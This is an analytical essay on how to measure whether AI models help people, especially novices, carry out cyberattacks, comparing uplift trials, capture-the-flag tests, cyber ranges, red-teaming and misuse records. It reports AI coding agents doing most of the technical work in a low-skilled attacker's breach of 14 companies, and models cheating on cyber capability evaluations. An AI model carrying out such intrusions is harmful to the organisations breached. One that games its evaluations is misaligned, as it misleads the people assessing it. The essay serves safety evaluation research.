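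The follow-up also changed the model, the interface and the user together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Perhaps the 2026 models would have helped novices just as much through a chatbot interface. To find out, researchers could randomly assign novices to four groups, combining either an old or a new model with either a chatbot or an agent.

One model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so its time and cost understate what it would have needed on a clean system. This probably doesn't change the overall conclusion, because the agent finished well within the eight-hour limit, but researchers who want to compare models should reset the target between runs.

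A trial of novices with the agent could be small, because the follow-up suggests a very large effect. If eight of ten novices completed a hard chain with the agent and none of ten did without it, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a study in which one inexperienced person used an agentic hacking tool on a reconstruction of a competition. The researchers compared the results with those of the previous year's 29 competitors. But a single person can't represent novices in general, and this one spent almost a year on the study, long enough to learn a lot.

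Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a real attacker. Researchers at OALABS analysed more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server that he had compromised. He gave vague instructions such as "recon this", and Claude Code did most of the technical work. The logs record breaches of at least 14 companies.

This case makes the inference about novices much more plausible, because the attacker seems to have had little skill and the targets were real. But we can't tell from it how often such people succeed, because nobody knows how many others tried the same thing and failed. And OALABS had the logs only because the attacker left them on someone else's machine, a mistake careful attackers are less likely to make.

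### What is left for the person to do

An agent that works by itself leaves less for a person to do, but someone still has to want to attack, get access to a model, choose a target and keep going. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. These sessions were ordinary use of the product, so they are only indirect evidence about attackers.

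Breaking Defense (2025) reports a similar division of labour in hacking. Anthropic estimated that Claude Code performed 80 to 90 per cent of tactical operations independently, while people made some key strategic choices, checked the agent's reports for errors and wrote the most sophisticated malware. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) expects AI to matter in cyber operations mainly by easing the shortage of experts. The remaining human work could still be a bottleneck, even if it takes only a tenth of the time.

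A novice using a chatbot may have to work through hours of confusing errors. Persisting is much easier with an agent, because the novice can tell it to start again. If each attempt had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, five attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. A trial that allowed only one attempt would therefore underestimate what a patient user could do.

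The difficult part of an attack may also shift to steps that CTFs don't cover. The OALABS logs contain no confirmation that the attacker made money from the 14 breaches, and most of the agents' policy blocks came when he asked how to profit from the stolen data. A trial with agents would need to test more of the work around the hacking itself, including whether novices can set up the agent, recognise a false report of success and use the access they gain.

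### How quickly the results age

The follow-up tested AI capabilities as of April 2026, a month before RAND published the trial. By publication, the trial's results were already out of date as a guide to what attackers could do with AI, although they remain valid for 2025 chatbots.

UK AISI's estimates of "time horizons" indicate how quickly models are improving. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the cyber time horizon at 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would more than triple in the roughly eight months between the trial's start and its publication.

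Tests of the AI alone also go out of date. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But testing the next model on the same network takes only days.

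Researchers can keep a human trial useful for longer by saving the conversations, which they can use to check a new model's advice without recruiting anyone. In their November 2026 reanalysis of Active Site's biology trial, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle poorly written prompts much better than the older ones, which matters because novices write many of them. Researchers still can't observe what the participants would have done with the better advice.

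The reanalysis also suggested that the computer-based step was harder, and the laboratory step perhaps easier, than the original coding had implied. Under that coding, 56 people in the AI group had passed the computer-based step, and 12 of them (21 per cent) had gone on to succeed in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had got the computer-based step right, so the success rate at the laboratory step could have been as high as 41 per cent.

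### What the other methods measure

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human uplift trial | How much AI access changes people's results | Recruitment and months of work | Models released since the trial |
| CTFs and other narrow tasks | Whether an AI can perform individual steps | Building the tasks, then little per run | Whether a person could use the help |
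| Cyber range (simulated network) | Whether an AI can link many steps together | Months of construction, then computing fees | The person, and often the defenders |
| Attack-cost analysis | Which steps AI could make cheaper for attackers | Expert time and data on past attacks | Effects that the experts fail to anticipate |
| Expert red-teaming | What skilled testers can get out of a model | Scarce specialists | What novices would get out of it |
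| Records of misuse | What known attackers did with AI | Detection and investigation | Undetected attackers, and the counterfactual |

Zero Energy is the most demanding of these model-only tests so far. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the network had stronger security controls than an earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

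Twelve successes in 12 runs would be hard to reconcile with a true success rate below about 74 per cent. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per run, or about $2,000 for 12 runs. The RAND trial, by comparison, would have taken more than 1,200 hours of participants' time if everyone had used the full eight hours. But the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

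The test also differed from a real attack because UK AISI disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers had intended. Without the safeguards, the result is a poor measure of what the public versions would do for an attacker today. It may better predict what attackers could do with future open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. UK AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier.

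Model-only results also depend on how much computing the testers use. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose by about the same amount each time researchers multiplied the computing budget by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. A failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Cheating can have the opposite effect, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may do better on the test than it would in a real attack. The institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

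Attack-cost analysis tries to connect such scores to actual harm. Analysts divide an attack into stages and estimate the time, money and expertise each requires. They test AI on the most demanding stages, for the same reason that uplift trials should concentrate on bottlenecks. Some researchers extend the analysis by asking experts how AI would affect the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks and the resulting damage. Expert estimates can cover parts of an attack that no laboratory could reproduce, but they depend on guesses about how attackers will behave.

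Red-teaming, where testers play the attacker, has an older history at RAND. In a 2024 RAND study of biological attack planning, teams were randomly assigned to use the web alone or the web with a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that the study had 15 teams and found no significant uplift (P = 0.64). Even if the teams had been evenly divided, a study that small would reliably detect only a difference of about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large. The paper also lists a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts in three groups tested Claude 3, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. That trial also found no significant uplift, but with about ten people per group it could have missed a moderate effect.

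Records of misuse have the advantage of covering real attackers. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's summary of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67 per cent of them used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, while 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network after breaking in. These percentages measure use, and uplift could follow a very different pattern. Many attackers may use AI to write malware they could have written themselves, while the few who use it inside a network may depend on it completely.

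Anthropic also found that the least-skilled attackers it studied used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most-skilled about 20. One would expect such a small gap if AI were levelling skills, as Aguirre and colleagues suspected from their trial. But Anthropic had no comparable group without AI, and it included only accounts for which it had enough detail. The attackers may also have used techniques that didn't work. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity, which would help with this last problem by showing which conversations led to attacks.

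### Human baselines and control groups

Some evaluations can look like uplift studies because they compare an AI with people. They use a human baseline, a set of human results, to judge how well the AI performs, whereas an uplift study uses a control group to measure how people perform without AI.

Suppose experts complete 80 per cent of a set of tasks, an AI working alone completes 40 per cent, novices with the AI complete 35 per cent and novices without it complete 10 per cent. The AI looks mediocre against the human baseline because it does half as well as the experts, but novices who use it succeed more than three times as often as the control group. If a company decided whether to release the model by testing whether it could match an expert, it would miss the increase in the number of capable attackers.

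In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on a live enterprise network against a human baseline of professional penetration testers, who break into networks with the owner's permission. They concluded that purpose-built agents can outperform 90 per cent of the professionals. The result is useful for judging how far an agent could replace expert labour, but it doesn't show what a novice would achieve with the same agent.

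In RAND's follow-up, the trial participants also served as a human baseline, although half of them had originally been a control group. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* also included results from experts, which allowed both kinds of comparison. Tang and colleagues did part of this for cybersecurity by studying how 41 people worked with AI in a live contest and comparing AI-assisted people with autonomous agents on the same challenges.

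Human-only teams in an open contest are also a baseline. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 competition had AI agents. This supports the suspicion, raised about NeuroGrid, that strong teams are more likely to bring agents. Hack The Box cautions, in ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026), that its findings do not show that AI improved the teams' performance.

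### Active defenders

Sperisen and colleagues think CTFs may be approaching saturation, where models solve nearly everything and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Saturation is the reverse of the floor effect that limited the human trial. They recommend testing AI against active defenders, who can detect and respond to attacks.

Results from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI security risks, support this recommendation. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100 per cent on individual tasks in network attack and vulnerability research, up from 94 and 85 per cent respectively for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, responding to the attack. The UK National Cyber Security Centre stressed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies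 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

Sperisen and colleagues warn that a test of offence alone leaves out defenders' use of AI. Suppose attackers can exploit a system 10 per cent of the time without AI and 40 per cent with it, and defenders fail to stop them 70 per cent of the time without AI and 20 per cent with it. The share of attacks that succeed is the product of the two rates, which is 7 per cent if neither side uses AI and 8 per cent if both do.

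| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 7% | 2% |
| Attackers with AI | 28% | 8% |

A capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise would show an uplift of 30 percentage points. If both attackers and defenders adopted AI, the rate of successful attacks would rise only from 7 to 8 per cent, but it would quadruple if only the attackers did. The overall effect therefore depends partly on how quickly defenders adopt AI, and many organisations are slow even to install security updates.

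Researchers have started to test AI at both attacking and defending systems. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which some agents attacked systems while others defended them. The attackers had no significant advantage, even when the researchers credited defenders only for fixing a system without disrupting its service. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that UK government teams used AI models to look for weaknesses in public government code. Measuring defensive uplift from such a pilot would require comparable teams to search the same code without AI.

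Aguirre and colleagues recommend that evaluators make studies of people working with AI a standard part of cybersecurity assessments, and that regulators require developers to report potential uplift. Most real networks still depend on people to investigate alerts, decide whether to shut systems down and restore them afterwards, so these studies could remain useful even if more capable agents leave attackers less to do. Researchers could randomly give some teams of defenders AI and have all the teams defend against the same agent. Such tests would be more complex and expensive than CTFs, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill, so researchers would have to choose the defenders as carefully as the RAND team had to choose its stand-ins for attackers.
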